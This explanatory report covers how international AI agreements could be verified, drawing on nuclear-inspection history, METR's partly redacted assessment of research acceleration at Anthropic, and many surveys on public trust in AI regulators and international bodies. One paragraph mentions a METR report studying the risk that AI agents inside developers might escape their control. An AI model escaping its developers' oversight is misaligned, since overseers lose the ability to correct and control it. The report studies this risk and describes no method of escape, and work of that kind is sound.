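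Daley recalls a failed negotiation in 1963 over a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. The two sides had other disputes too, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Each government chose its number of inspections by deciding how much doubt it could accept, not by technical calculation. If one of 50 suspicious tremors in a year had been a test, three random inspections would have found it 6% of the time and seven 14%. Governments that set up an AI inspectorate would also have to decide how much doubt to accept.

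David Sully, who runs the London technology company Advai, once worked for the organisation in Vienna that monitors nuclear tests. At UNIDIR's 2025 conference, UN News reported, he pointed out that AI-guided weapons, unlike nuclear arms, have no forensic signatures. A nuclear test shakes the ground and may release radioactive gas, but the wreckage of a drone may not show whether a person or a program chose its target. Sully supports regulation, but he called the policing of international rules "the bit nobody wants to address" and said it would be a huge obstacle until somebody addressed it.

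Sully's objection is strongest against rules on how armed forces use AI, because a lawful weapon and a forbidden one may differ by only a few lines of software. It is weaker against limits on large training runs, which need thousands of chips and a great deal of power. This is a problem for the UN's military talks, which focus on weapons and the battlefield. Most research on verification concerns data centres, and civilian companies own most of the important ones. For now, it is almost impossible to check a promise to keep humans involved in decisions about force, like the one Trump and Xi made in Shenzhen.

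### What happened when outsiders checked Anthropic

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR, an American non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, was given unusual access to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. From August to October 2026, METR saw internal training data and test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Most of its team concluded that progress on clearly defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed compared with the period between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

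METR controlled the methods and conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR disclosed that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a commercial motive, but it could also be a safety one, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could add to the risks of fast AI research. METR admitted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

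The exercise still produced information that Anthropic's own publications had not. Brinsa recounts that in August the company publicly said AI had sped up its research significantly but had not doubled its pace. METR also read a confidential version, which included a central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up and a caveat that the true figure might be higher. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low, but judged that the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

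METR's critics think it was in no position to check anyone. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), written in September before the results appeared, argued that METR was too small, too close socially to AI company staff, and dependent on access that Anthropic could withdraw at any time. METR has acknowledged some of these social ties. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models. The published results weaken the suspicion that METR would repeat what Anthropic wanted, but Anthropic decided how much of the evidence anyone else could see.

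Secrecy does not always interfere this much. Earlier in 2026, METR studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Two exercises are too few to establish a pattern, but it would make sense for companies to guard evidence about the speed of their research more closely than evidence about its dangers.

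The problem would be worse between rival governments. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because access that reassures a rival can also expose weaknesses the rival could exploit in a war. Better tools for analysing the evidence do not necessarily help, because they may also let the inspecting side infer more than it was entitled to learn.

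One remedy is to ask narrower questions. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* recommends that the parties choose a small set of claims that outsiders can check, and keep models, customer data and the rest of the infrastructure private. METR had chosen a broad question, and much of the evidence that Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations. Inspectors could instead check whether a training run exceeded an agreed size, and publish a yes or no answer with little other information.

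### Trust in the verifiers

Verification moves trust from the rival to other parties, as the last column of the methods table shows. China would have to rely on mostly American-designed chips, or persuade the United States to rely on Chinese ones. Both countries would depend on inspectors who might make mistakes or secretly work for a government. Intelligence agencies can search for hidden sites without anyone's permission, but other countries can rarely check their claims. Verification achieves little if a government distrusts these parties too.

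Supporters of verification can reply that some things are easier to trust than a rival government, which has a direct interest in lying about its own training runs. Two examples are a device that engineers from both countries have taken apart and approved, and an inspection team whose members come from both sides and watch each other. Baker and colleagues would also use several methods at once, so that no single supplier or agency could deceive everyone.

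The value of combining verification methods depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose three methods each miss a certain kind of breach 30% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that they share a flaw that makes all of them useless, perhaps because the same company supplied the parts. The chance that all three miss the breach then rises to about 12%. Replacing one of the three with a whistleblower programme would help more than adding a fourth method that uses that company's parts.

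Baker and colleagues warn that a system powerful enough to monitor the world's AI chips might leak secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it, especially if the monitoring hardware could also shut chips down. They propose requiring several parties to approve any such action. This would protect governments from each other, but it would not necessarily protect citizens from an action that all the governments involved supported.

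Even good evidence has to persuade people who were not there when the inspectors collected it. In early 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The American and British governments relied on their own intelligence agencies instead and invaded, and afterwards found no such programme. Any government that accuses a rival of a secret training run will now face citizens and allies who remember the Iraq case, and may have to ask them to bear the burden of a response without showing them the evidence.

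## Whom the public trusts to govern AI

To get its citizens to accept an agreement on AI, or to support a response when a rival breaks one, a government needs them to believe somebody, such as its own officials, foreign inspectors or a UN body. Surveys give some idea of whom people tend to believe, but the results seem to conflict. Depending on the survey, Americans trust their own government most, trust it no more than the European Union, or would rather have a partnership govern AI.

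Much of the conflict between findings arises because researchers ask different questions. Some ask whom people trust to regulate AI, and others ask who should run it. Still others ask what kind of rules people prefer, which people can answer without trusting anyone to carry out those rules.

### Which rules people prefer

The fullest evidence about preferences comes from *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), which surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey company Dynata questioned at least 2,000 people in each country in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between proposals with randomly varied features, which allowed the researchers to estimate how much each feature affected the choice.

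Each proposal for regulating AI aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply at either the national or the international level. Respondents compared nine pairs of proposals, three each for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, after reading a short account of the benefits and risks in each area.

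Suppose someone prefers an international safety rule written by companies to a national innovation rule written by the government. They might care about safety or dislike the government, and that one choice doesn't show which. But across the experiment's about 128,000 pairs, safety and innovation appeared equally often with each of the other features, so the effects of those features cancel out.

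Safety had the largest effect. Respondents chose about 56% of the proposals that aimed at safety and 44% of those that aimed at innovation, a gap of 12 percentage points. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim couldn't affect the choice. In the other 57%, the gap was about 21 points (12 divided by 0.57), which means respondents picked safety over innovation roughly 60% of the time.

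The average also doesn't show how firmly individuals hold this view. It would be the same if everyone leaned mildly towards safety or if one person in five always chose it and the rest ignored the aim.

Respondents also preferred governments to companies and international rules to national ones, but by only about 3 points in each case. People therefore seem to care more about what the rules are for than about who writes them. On these figures, respondents would still prefer a safety rule that companies wrote for one country to an innovation rule that governments wrote for the whole world.

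The preferences differed by country:

| Country | Safety or innovation | Governments or companies | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| China | Safety, weakly | Governments | National |
| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
| India | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
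| United Kingdom | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |

The Chinese preference for safety was not statistically significant, so it could plausibly be due to chance. The preference for international rules was stronger for warfare than for the workplace or policing, which looks encouraging for the UN's talks on military AI. But the two countries that matter most were again exceptions, as Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules on warfare and Americans had no clear preference.

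### How firm the smaller preferences are

Some respondents answered carelessly. Lundgren and Tallberg included a question that told people to ignore its apparent subject and select only "Radio" and "TikTok" from a list. About 39% failed, including more than half of the Indian respondents. People who passed had slightly stronger preferences, so inattention probably made the measured preferences look weaker rather than creating them.

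People chose the first proposal in a pair about 56% of the time, whatever it contained, so position affected choices more than whether governments or companies would write the rules. The preferences for international rules and for governments averaged only 3 points, and both were about 3 points stronger in the last of the three subject areas a person saw than in the first. They therefore depended heavily on how many questions people had already answered. The preference for safety did not change significantly with the order.

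Online panels also reach too few people with little schooling, so Dynata gave extra weight to those it did reach. Some Indian respondents counted 17 times as much as the average respondent. By a standard approximation, the 2,060 Indian respondents provide about as much information as 307 equally weighted people, and the figure for South Africa is about the same. The lack of a clear preference between governments and companies in these countries may therefore be mostly noise. Without the weights, Indians also significantly preferred governments.

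### Trust in government and demand for rules

The survey also asked how far people agreed that AI requires regulation. The average was 5.28 on a scale of 1 to 7, and every country's average was above the midpoint. After Lundgren and Tallberg accounted for traits such as age and education, neither trust in government nor trust in technology companies made a significant difference to support for regulation.

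Trust did have some bearing on who people thought should write the rules. People with more confidence in their government more strongly preferred government rules, and people with more confidence in the UN leaned slightly more towards international ones. These comparisons were exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to them in advance. They suggest that support for regulation is a poor measure of confidence in regulators, which weakens the mandate Latvia's delegate drew from that support in Geneva.

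The UN rarely appears in other surveys about governing AI. In this one it appeared only in a background question, and the proposals referred to an "international level" without naming any body. A respondent who favours international rules might be thinking of the UN, a treaty among democracies or nothing in particular.

### "None of the above"

Sargent and colleagues surveyed 2,000 American adults for RAND in March and April 2025. Most wanted powerful AI monitored, with 78% rating the importance of this at 6 or more out of 10 and 48% giving it a 10. The survey then asked, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" Respondents had to choose one of seven answers: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" or "none of the above".

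The most common answer was "none of the above", but more than half of the people who chose something else picked one of the two partnerships. This is surprising because 72% of the whole sample rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10, and the same share rated their worry about Chinese leadership at least that high.

There is some support for the interpretation Sargent and colleagues favour, that "none of the above" reflects a lack of opinion. The survey had no "don't know" option, so people without a view had no other suitable answer. In a statistical model of the answers, people who cared more about American leadership were more likely to choose each of the other six answers over "none of the above". This is what one would expect if "none of the above" mainly attracted people who had thought little about the subject.

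The results for monitoring fit that reading less well. People who cared more about monitoring were more likely to choose a multinational partnership or the US government over "none of the above", but less likely to choose private firms. In the model, someone who rated monitoring at 10 instead of 5 had nearly three times the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none", but about 40% lower odds of choosing private firms. Some people who chose "none" may have cared a great deal about oversight but trusted nobody on the list enough to choose them.

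*What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a research review, cites a July 2023 poll in which 82% of American voters agreed that technology executives could not be trusted to regulate their own industry. In another survey that year, 63% of Americans thought government regulators did not understand new technologies well enough to regulate them. People who agreed with both statements might well choose "none of the above" if asked whom they trusted.

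The people who gave this answer probably include both some who have no opinion and some who distrust every candidate, in unknown proportions. A future survey could separate them by offering both "I don't know" and "I trust none of these". The difference matters to governments because people with no opinion may accept whatever body their leaders set up, while the others will want to see evidence first.

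The phrase "manage and operate" in RAND's question causes a further problem. At present AI companies operate their own models, and a regulator would check them. A person could sensibly want a company to run a model and a public body to inspect it, but the question didn't let respondents express that view. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a global survey report by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, gives separate results on who should regulate AI and on confidence in those who develop and use it.

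### Trust in one's own side and in rivals

Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, ran parallel surveys in the United States and China. People in both countries trusted their own government most and the other's least, with the EU, technology firms and research institutes in between. Li specified in a 2025 talk on the same research, *Public Trust Toward Global AI Governance in Geopolitical Rivals*, that this was trust to lead global efforts to govern AI.

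If that is right, a body led by either power would start with a bad reputation in the other's country. An organisation that is nobody's first choice might be easier for both publics to accept. The Chinese answers may overstate trust in the government, though, because people under an authoritarian government may hesitate to tell a stranger that they distrust it.

Li also found that people who thought AI was good for society and supported international cooperation had more trust in everyone, including the rival. Li suggests that messages about shared benefits might narrow the gap. But these people may be more trusting by temperament, in which case the messages would do little to raise other people's trust.

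The Pew Research Center's survey covers far more countries, but not China. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports interviews with 28,333 people in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and with 3,605 Americans in March. The interviewers asked how much people trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. The table gives the share who had "some" or "a lot" of trust. The median is the middle figure when the 25 countries are ranked, so it doesn't describe the world's population.

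| Country surveyed | Own country | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 25 countries | 55% | 53% | 37% | 27% |
| United States | 44% | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| Germany | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% |
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
| Greece | 22% | 38% | 37% | 34% |
| Kenya | 54% | 58% | 62% | 61% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |

The pattern Li found is not universal. Greeks, Kenyans and Nigerians trusted the three outside powers more than their own country. Americans' trust in US regulation was barely higher than their trust in EU regulation. Among Republicans and Republican leaners, 54% had at least some trust in US regulation, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners.

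People's trust in a government to regulate AI may have had little to do with AI. In Turkey, 57% of people who liked the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those who disliked it. Poushter and colleagues found a similar pattern for the EU and China. In most countries, supporters of the governing party were also more likely to trust their own country to regulate AI, so an election could change the figures even if the regulator did nothing different. Trust in their own country's regulation was highest among Indians, at 89%, but fewer than half of them had heard or read even a little about AI, so many were presumably expressing confidence in India in general.

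Trust in AI models also depends on where the models come from. In 2026 the London consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* notes that China was not among them. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that people trusted models from their own country most, followed by Japanese and then American models. Chinese models attracted both strong trust and strong distrust, even though respondents in 11 countries thought China was ahead of the United States. Most of those who said they distrusted American models used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway. Either they trusted the models more than they said or they felt they had no good alternative.

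### Newer polls and conflicting results

Several American polls from the past year asked about domestic regulation. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters. When asked who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, and about one in ten wanted no regulation. A second Fox News poll, described in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026), found that 77% thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

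The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports that 65% of the 1,330 people surveyed in February and March 2026 said the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% said it had done too much. Among Republicans, 53% said it had done too little, though more of them tend to trust the government on AI while their party is in power. About half of all respondents (52%) wanted the federal government to take the lead instead of the states.

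| Survey | Date and sample | What people had to answer | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lundgren and Tallberg | December 2025; 14,239 people in seven countries | Which of two proposals they preferred | Safety ahead by 12 points; governments and international rules ahead by about 3 |
| Sargent and colleagues | March–April 2025; 2,000 US adults | Whom they would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI | "None of the above" first; partnerships popular among the rest |
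| Li | Published October 2025; US and China | How far they trusted each party to lead global AI governance | Own government first, rival last |
| Poushter and colleagues | January–April 2025; about 32,000 people in 25 countries | How far they trusted each power to regulate AI effectively | Medians: own country 55%, EU 53%, US 37%, China 27% |
| The Next Web (Public First poll) | 2026; over 18,000 people in 15 countries | Whose AI models they trusted | Own country first, then Japan and the US |
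| Balara (Fox News poll) | December 2025; 1,001 US registered voters | Who should oversee AI | Industry 28%, states 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026; 1,330 Americans | Whether government had done too much or too little | 65% too little |

The form of the question explains several of the conflicts between surveys. Pew's respondents could say that they trusted both the United States and the EU, while RAND's had to pick one answer. If everyone in a country had some trust in their government and slightly more in a multinational partnership, a poll that asked about each separately would find that 100% trusted the government, while a poll that allowed only one choice would find that nobody chose it.

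The results also depend on which answers a poll offers. RAND offered "none of the above", and it was the most common answer. In the Fox News poll, the reported answers add up to nearly 100%, so almost everybody chose a regulator or no regulation. That poll had no international option, so it can't show whether voters would have wanted one. In it, 28% chose the technology industry, although 82% said in 2023 that the industry's executives could not regulate themselves. It is easy to agree with a criticism of executives, but some people may still prefer them to politicians.

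A single word in a survey question may affect the answers. In the Pew survey, 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI "effectively", and Greeks had the least trust in their own. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI "responsibly", the lowest share of any country in that comparison. Some people may think a government capable of regulating AI but unlikely to do it responsibly. The results may also differ because one question was about the "country" and the other about the "government", and because the surveys covered different countries.

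Differences in the samples also make the results harder to compare. Samples of registered voters don't represent all adults. Pew interviewed Indians in person, where politeness may encourage trusting answers, while Dynata recruited them online.

Changes over time are harder to judge. The July 2023 poll cited by Dreksler and colleagues also found that 41% of American voters preferred international regulation of AI, while 24% preferred national regulation. By December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear American preference. Americans may have changed their minds, but the 2023 pollsters had first given them arguments for both sides, and nobody has asked the same question in both years. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' general attitudes towards AI had worsened after improving for two years. The surveys of the Chinese public took place before the American and Chinese presidents agreed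 on an incident channel in September 2026, so they can't show whether that agreement changed anyone's opinion of the rival country.

### Does trust in institutions carry over to AI?

Many researchers think that people who trust their institutions are more likely to trust AI, because they expect those institutions to keep it under control. This theory of *trust transfer* matters to the dispute over what should come first. If it were reliable, governments that built good institutions would also gain public acceptance of AI, and governments with bad institutions could expect their citizens to resist it.

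The evidence on whom the public trusts to govern AI is substantial but mostly indirect. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes. In Taiwan, for example, people with more confidence in government and companies were more accepting of AI. People in a British study of care during childbirth considered universities and the National Health Service more trustworthy developers than private companies. But nearly 60% of the studies relied on surveys and only about 12% on survey experiments, so most could show that two kinds of trust were correlated, but not that one caused the other.

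Trust in institutions may also transfer to some AI systems and not to others. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in China who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products. Those who trusted China's institutions more favored the Chinese model DeepSeek more strongly over the American ChatGPT, especially in emotional trust. The sample was small and included many young students, so it is weak evidence about China as a whole. If the pattern holds more widely, though, strong national institutions could increase confidence in a country's own AI without making its citizens more comfortable with a rival's.

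*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), a much larger study, casts doubt on the simple theory. It analysed provisional World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories, who were asked whether AI was good or bad for humanity. The best predictor of a favourable answer was a belief that science and technology make the world better. Confidence in institutions also predicted a favourable answer in some groups, but in the model that pooled all the countries, having more confidence in government than one's compatriots could predict an unfavourable view of AI.

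Flanders and Nungsari suggest that people may welcome AI either because they trust the authorities to govern it or because they think the authorities are corrupt or incompetent and hope a machine will be fairer. For example, a citizen who has paid bribes to get a permit might be glad to apply to a computer instead. The data cannot show how common either attitude is, since nobody asked respondents whether they wanted AI to replace a particular institution.

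Feelings about AI may also affect trust in its regulators. In 19 of the countries that Poushter and colleagues studied, people who were excited about AI were more likely to trust their own country to regulate it than people who were worried about it. In Greece the figures were 51% and 16%. In 15 countries, excited people were also more likely to trust China as a regulator, and it seems unlikely that trust in Chinese regulators made people in so many other countries excited about AI. More plausibly, people who like AI worry less about who controls it, or some people give trusting answers to everything. If feelings about AI do affect trust in regulators, a serious accident could reduce trust in bodies that had nothing to do with it, as Denmark's technology ambassador feared.

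An experiment could help settle whether trust carries over from one party to another. Researchers might tell a random half of a sample about a regulator that ignored a dangerous fault, then compare the two halves' trust in AI systems. Until there are more such studies, the safest conclusion is that trust carries over in some places and between some parties. A new inspectorate shouldn't count on inheriting the public's trust in the governments that set it up, particularly in countries where people distrust one of them.

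### What opinion can tell a negotiator

Judging by these surveys, an agreement presented as a safety measure has a good chance of public approval in many countries. Negotiators may misjudge this. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people with high education, a high income and a managerial or professional job with people who had none of these. The first group, which includes most diplomats, was about 8 points less in favor of putting safety ahead of innovation and had a stronger preference for government rules. Negotiators' own instincts, and those of the people they meet, are therefore a poor guide to public opinion.

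The surveys can also help in choosing who should present the evidence. In the United States, 76% of people had little or no trust in China to regulate AI. A Chinese declaration that a data centre is obeying the rules would reassure very few Americans, and Li's results suggest that most Chinese people would be just as sceptical of an American one. People in each country might more readily accept a joint report if their own inspectors had signed it. No survey described here tested this, but it fits what people say about their own side and the rival.

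Support for international rules in general is only weak evidence that people would support a particular agreement. Respondents in the seven-country experiment did not have to accept foreign inspectors in their country's data centres, or slower medical progress, in return for safety. They may also want international rules without expecting them to work. In one survey cited by Dreksler and colleagues, 58% of British adults doubted that countries could cooperate effectively on AI safety.

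Public opinion also cannot settle technical questions, such as how many sites to inspect or whether a monitoring device is secure. Under the argument from consent, the public should have a say in how much risk to accept, but to measure that, pollsters would have to ask about actual risks and costs, and most of these surveys did not.

Pollsters could ask more useful questions before a negotiation by describing two inspectorates and letting people choose between them, as Lundgren and Tallberg did. The two could differ in who appoints the inspectors, what they may see, whether a rival takes part and what the scheme costs. The answers would show which features people are willing to give up, and a negotiator needs to know this when the other side asks for a concession.

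## Whether better procedures make people trust international bodies more

The case for building institutions first assumes that people will notice good conduct and respond to it with trust. Nobody seems to have tested this on an international AI inspectorate. Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment did not vary how open, inclusive or expert the rule-makers were. *The public legitimacy of artificial intelligence governance* (Lünich and Starke, 2026) reviewed surveys from many countries and found that people judge AI governance by how transparent, fair and accountable it seems to them, as well as by its results. Whether real changes in procedure alter these perceptions is a separate question, and most of the evidence on it comes from older international organisations.

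### Experiments on procedure and results

*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports a survey of about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in late 2016. A control group rated its confidence in the UN and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) from 0 to 10. Everyone else first read a favourable sentence, for instance that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public. Each of the six kinds of sentence went to about 820 people. The table shows how far each kind raised average confidence above the control group's.

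| | Democratic | Technocratic | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Public meetings: 0.43 | Prompt decisions: 0.46 | Equal say for countries: 0.26 |
| Results | More democracy within countries: 0.53 | Problems solved: 0.37 | Benefits shared equally: 0.38 |

All six effects were statistically significant. They average 0.38 for procedure and 0.43 for results, which is too close to tell which is larger. The largest effect is about the same size as the gap between the control group's confidence in the UN on security and its confidence in the IMF.

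The results also differed by subject. On military conflict, only the two democratic qualities made a significant difference. For the IMF, every quality except an equal say did, and for the UN's work on climate change, none did. Dellmuth and colleagues consider one possible explanation, that people demand more of organisations with more power, and the UN's climate talks have very little. If so, people would demand little of a UN panel that only publishes reports and a good deal of an inspectorate that could enter data centres. But people may already have made up their minds about the climate talks, since the survey took place less than a year after countries signed the Paris Agreement. Each subject also had fewer answers than the pooled results, so the researchers could have missed some real effects.

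In a later conjoint experiment, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023, *Communication about Authority and Purpose*) showed 2,044 Germans and 2,048 Americans pairs of invented organisations that differed in several features. Respondents rated their confidence in each organisation from 1 to 9.

| Change in the organisation | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making is public, not confidential | +0.46 | +0.46 |
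| Citizens have a say, not only powerful countries | +0.55 | +0.63 |
| All countries benefit equally, not some more than others | +0.32 | +0.37 |
| It solves most important problems, not few | +0.29 | +0.39 |
| It has extensive power over members, not limited power | −0.22 | −0.18 |

Procedure had a larger effect than performance in this comparison, but the size of each effect depends on how much the alternatives differ. An organisation in which only powerful countries have a say is close to the worst case for procedure, while one that solves few important problems still solves some. Performance might have had the larger effect if failure had been described more harshly.

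The researchers also predicted confidence in the least and most attractive organisations they could assemble. The figures were about 4.3 and 6.0 in the United States, and 4.2 and 5.9 in Germany. Part of the difference came from the organisation's purpose and power, so even a complete overhaul of procedure would change average confidence by less.

An AI inspectorate would start at a disadvantage because it would need extensive power and have to keep much of its work confidential. If the effects of power and confidentiality add up, Americans would rate it about 0.7 points below a weak, open body with the same purpose and results. Giving citizens a say, instead of only powerful countries, would make up most of that difference.

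Good results may not make up for bad procedure. In experiments on cross-border air pollution, with samples of 3,000 in Germany and the United Kingdom, the prospect of better results hardly changed how people judged the process, but a poor process made them less tolerant of poor results. A body whose work will take years to show results therefore has a reason to get its procedures right early.

Procedure and results may also affect different attitudes. *Public opinion and international organizations* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2025) reviews two experiments on the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Information about the bank's procedures affected people's trust in it but not their support for its policies, while information about its performance affected support for its policies but not trust.

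The experiments provide little evidence about expertise or independence, the qualities that matter most for a scientific panel. Dellmuth and colleagues count expertise as a technocratic quality, but their respondents read about speed instead. The 2025 review mentions a study of the World Health Organization (WHO) during the COVID-19 pandemic, which found that the WHO's endorsement increased support for public health measures only among people who rated its expertise very highly. An expert body may therefore have trouble persuading people who doubt experts.

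Respondents in these experiments became more confident after reading a single unsupported sentence about an organisation they could not check. The experiments therefore show only that *claims* about good procedure raise confidence, and a badly run organisation can make the same claims.

### Reform as a defence against criticism

*Effects of Self-Legitimation and Delegitimation on Public Attitudes toward International Organizations* (Ghassim, 2024) reports experiments on support for the UN, the World Bank and the WHO. They were run in 2021 with more than 32,000 people in ten countries, including Egypt, Indonesia, Kenya and France. Neither institutional reforms nor the organisations' praise of themselves raised support on their own. Both generally cancelled out the limited damage from government criticism and citizen protests.

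This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 experiment, in which favourable sentences did raise confidence. Perhaps news of a reform also reminds people that something needed reforming. Whatever the explanation, Ghassim's results suggest that an organisation should value good procedures partly because its defenders can cite them when a government attacks it, even if the procedures may do little to raise confidence at other times.

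### The climate panel after 2009

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) offers a test outside surveys, because it changed its procedures after a scandal. In November 2009 somebody published more than a thousand emails stolen from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, some of whom had written parts of IPCC reports. Critics called the emails proof of manipulation. British inquiries cleared the scientists of dishonesty but criticised their reluctance to share data.

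Two months later the IPCC admitted a real mistake. Its 2007 report had said that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035. The date came from a campaign group's report, which had taken it from a magazine article. The IPCC's rules for checking such sources were adequate on paper, but people had not followed them. Reviewers had queried the passage before publication, and the authors let it stand.

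In March 2010 the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine how the panel worked. The review, published that August, found the assessment process successful overall but wanted stronger management and more discipline. Over the next two years governments agreed on:

- a procedure for handling suspected errors
- a conflict-of-interest policy
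- an executive committee
- clearer guidance on uncertainty and on sources that had not been through peer review

Governments did not follow all of the review's advice. It had recommended that the executive committee include independent members, some from outside climate science, but governments left them out.

Surveys by Yale and George Mason universities found that the share of Americans who trusted scientists as a source on global warming fell from 83% in late 2008 to 74% in January 2010. The drop was mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. But a Stanford University poll in June 2010 found no decline in trust in environmental scientists.

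The timing also suggests that the scandal did not cause all of the decline in belief. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who saw solid evidence of warming fell from 71% in April 2008 to 57% in October 2009, before the emails became public. The recession and party politics are plausible causes. The reforms could not have started the recovery either. In the Yale and George Mason surveys, belief that warming was happening rose from 57% in January 2010 to 61% in June, two months before the review appeared.

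These figures are about scientists in general or the climate, not the IPCC itself, so they can't show whether the reforms restored confidence in the panel. The reforms may still have made it more trustworthy. Its next major assessment, in 2013 and 2014, caused no comparable scandal, perhaps partly because of tighter checking.

### Citizens' assemblies and the people outside them

Supporters of citizens' assemblies hope that people will trust a decision more if others like them have had a say. In a survey experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium, the political scientists Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere compared decisions involving an assembly with ordinary decisions by elected politicians. Holding an assembly increased political support when the government adopted all its recommendations, but when the government adopted none, support was lower than with no assembly.

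That is a warning for a global assembly on AI, since the Global Dialogue could not adopt its recommendations.

Referendums provide some non-experimental evidence. In 2004 an assembly of 160 citizens in British Columbia, Canada, proposed a new voting system. Nearly 58% of voters supported it the following year, just short of the 60% required. People who knew about the assembly were more likely to vote yes, apparently partly because its members were ordinary citizens. In a second vote in 2009, only 39% supported the system. Memory of the assembly was fading by then, but the question and the campaign had also changed, so it is hard to say how much the assembly's absence mattered.

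From 2010, Oregon had small groups of randomly selected voters study a ballot proposal and write a one-page statement, which the state printed in the official voters' pamphlet so that other voters would see it. Reading the statement improved people's knowledge of the proposal, but only about half of voters had heard of the scheme by election day.

All of this evidence is domestic. An international assembly would not have a pamphlet sent to every household or a referendum that gave people a reason to read it. Its best chance would probably be to work through national governments that had promised in advance to respond.

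### Why the effects shrink outside experiments

Everyone in a treatment group reads about the procedure, but most people never will in ordinary life. According to the Yale and George Mason researchers, only 29% of Americans had heard of the stolen emails by January 2010, although the story had made news worldwide. Far fewer have probably heard of the IPCC's new conflict-of-interest policy.

In the 2019 experiment, reading about public meetings raised people's confidence by 0.43 points on average. If only 5% of the public hears of such a change and reacts in the same way, average confidence across the whole public rises by 0.02 points.

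An ordinary poll would not detect a rise of 0.02 points. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a reasonable guess for a scale from 0 to 10, then with 1,000 people surveyed before a reform and 1,000 after, a difference of less than about 0.2 could easily be due to chance. Detecting a rise of 0.02 reliably would take more than 200,000 people in each survey. The rise would reach 0.2 only if about half the public heard of the reform, which is roughly the share of Oregon voters who knew of that state's scheme. So a poll that shows no change after a reform doesn't prove that the reform had no effect on those who knew about it.

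Dellmuth and colleagues argue that their experiment probably understates the real effect, because people who live with an institution learn about its qualities repeatedly rather than once. This argument is less convincing for an AI inspectorate, which most people would hear about only in the news, and probably only when something had gone wrong. The 2025 review finds that negative messages about international organisations generally have more effect than positive ones.

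People may not connect what they hear with a particular body either. In a study that questioned the same Americans five times, respondents had stable opinions of international organisations but rarely distinguished one from another. Republicans considered a fictitious organisation more liberal when it was described as international rather than national. Even a careful new AI body might therefore inherit most of its reputation from the UN.

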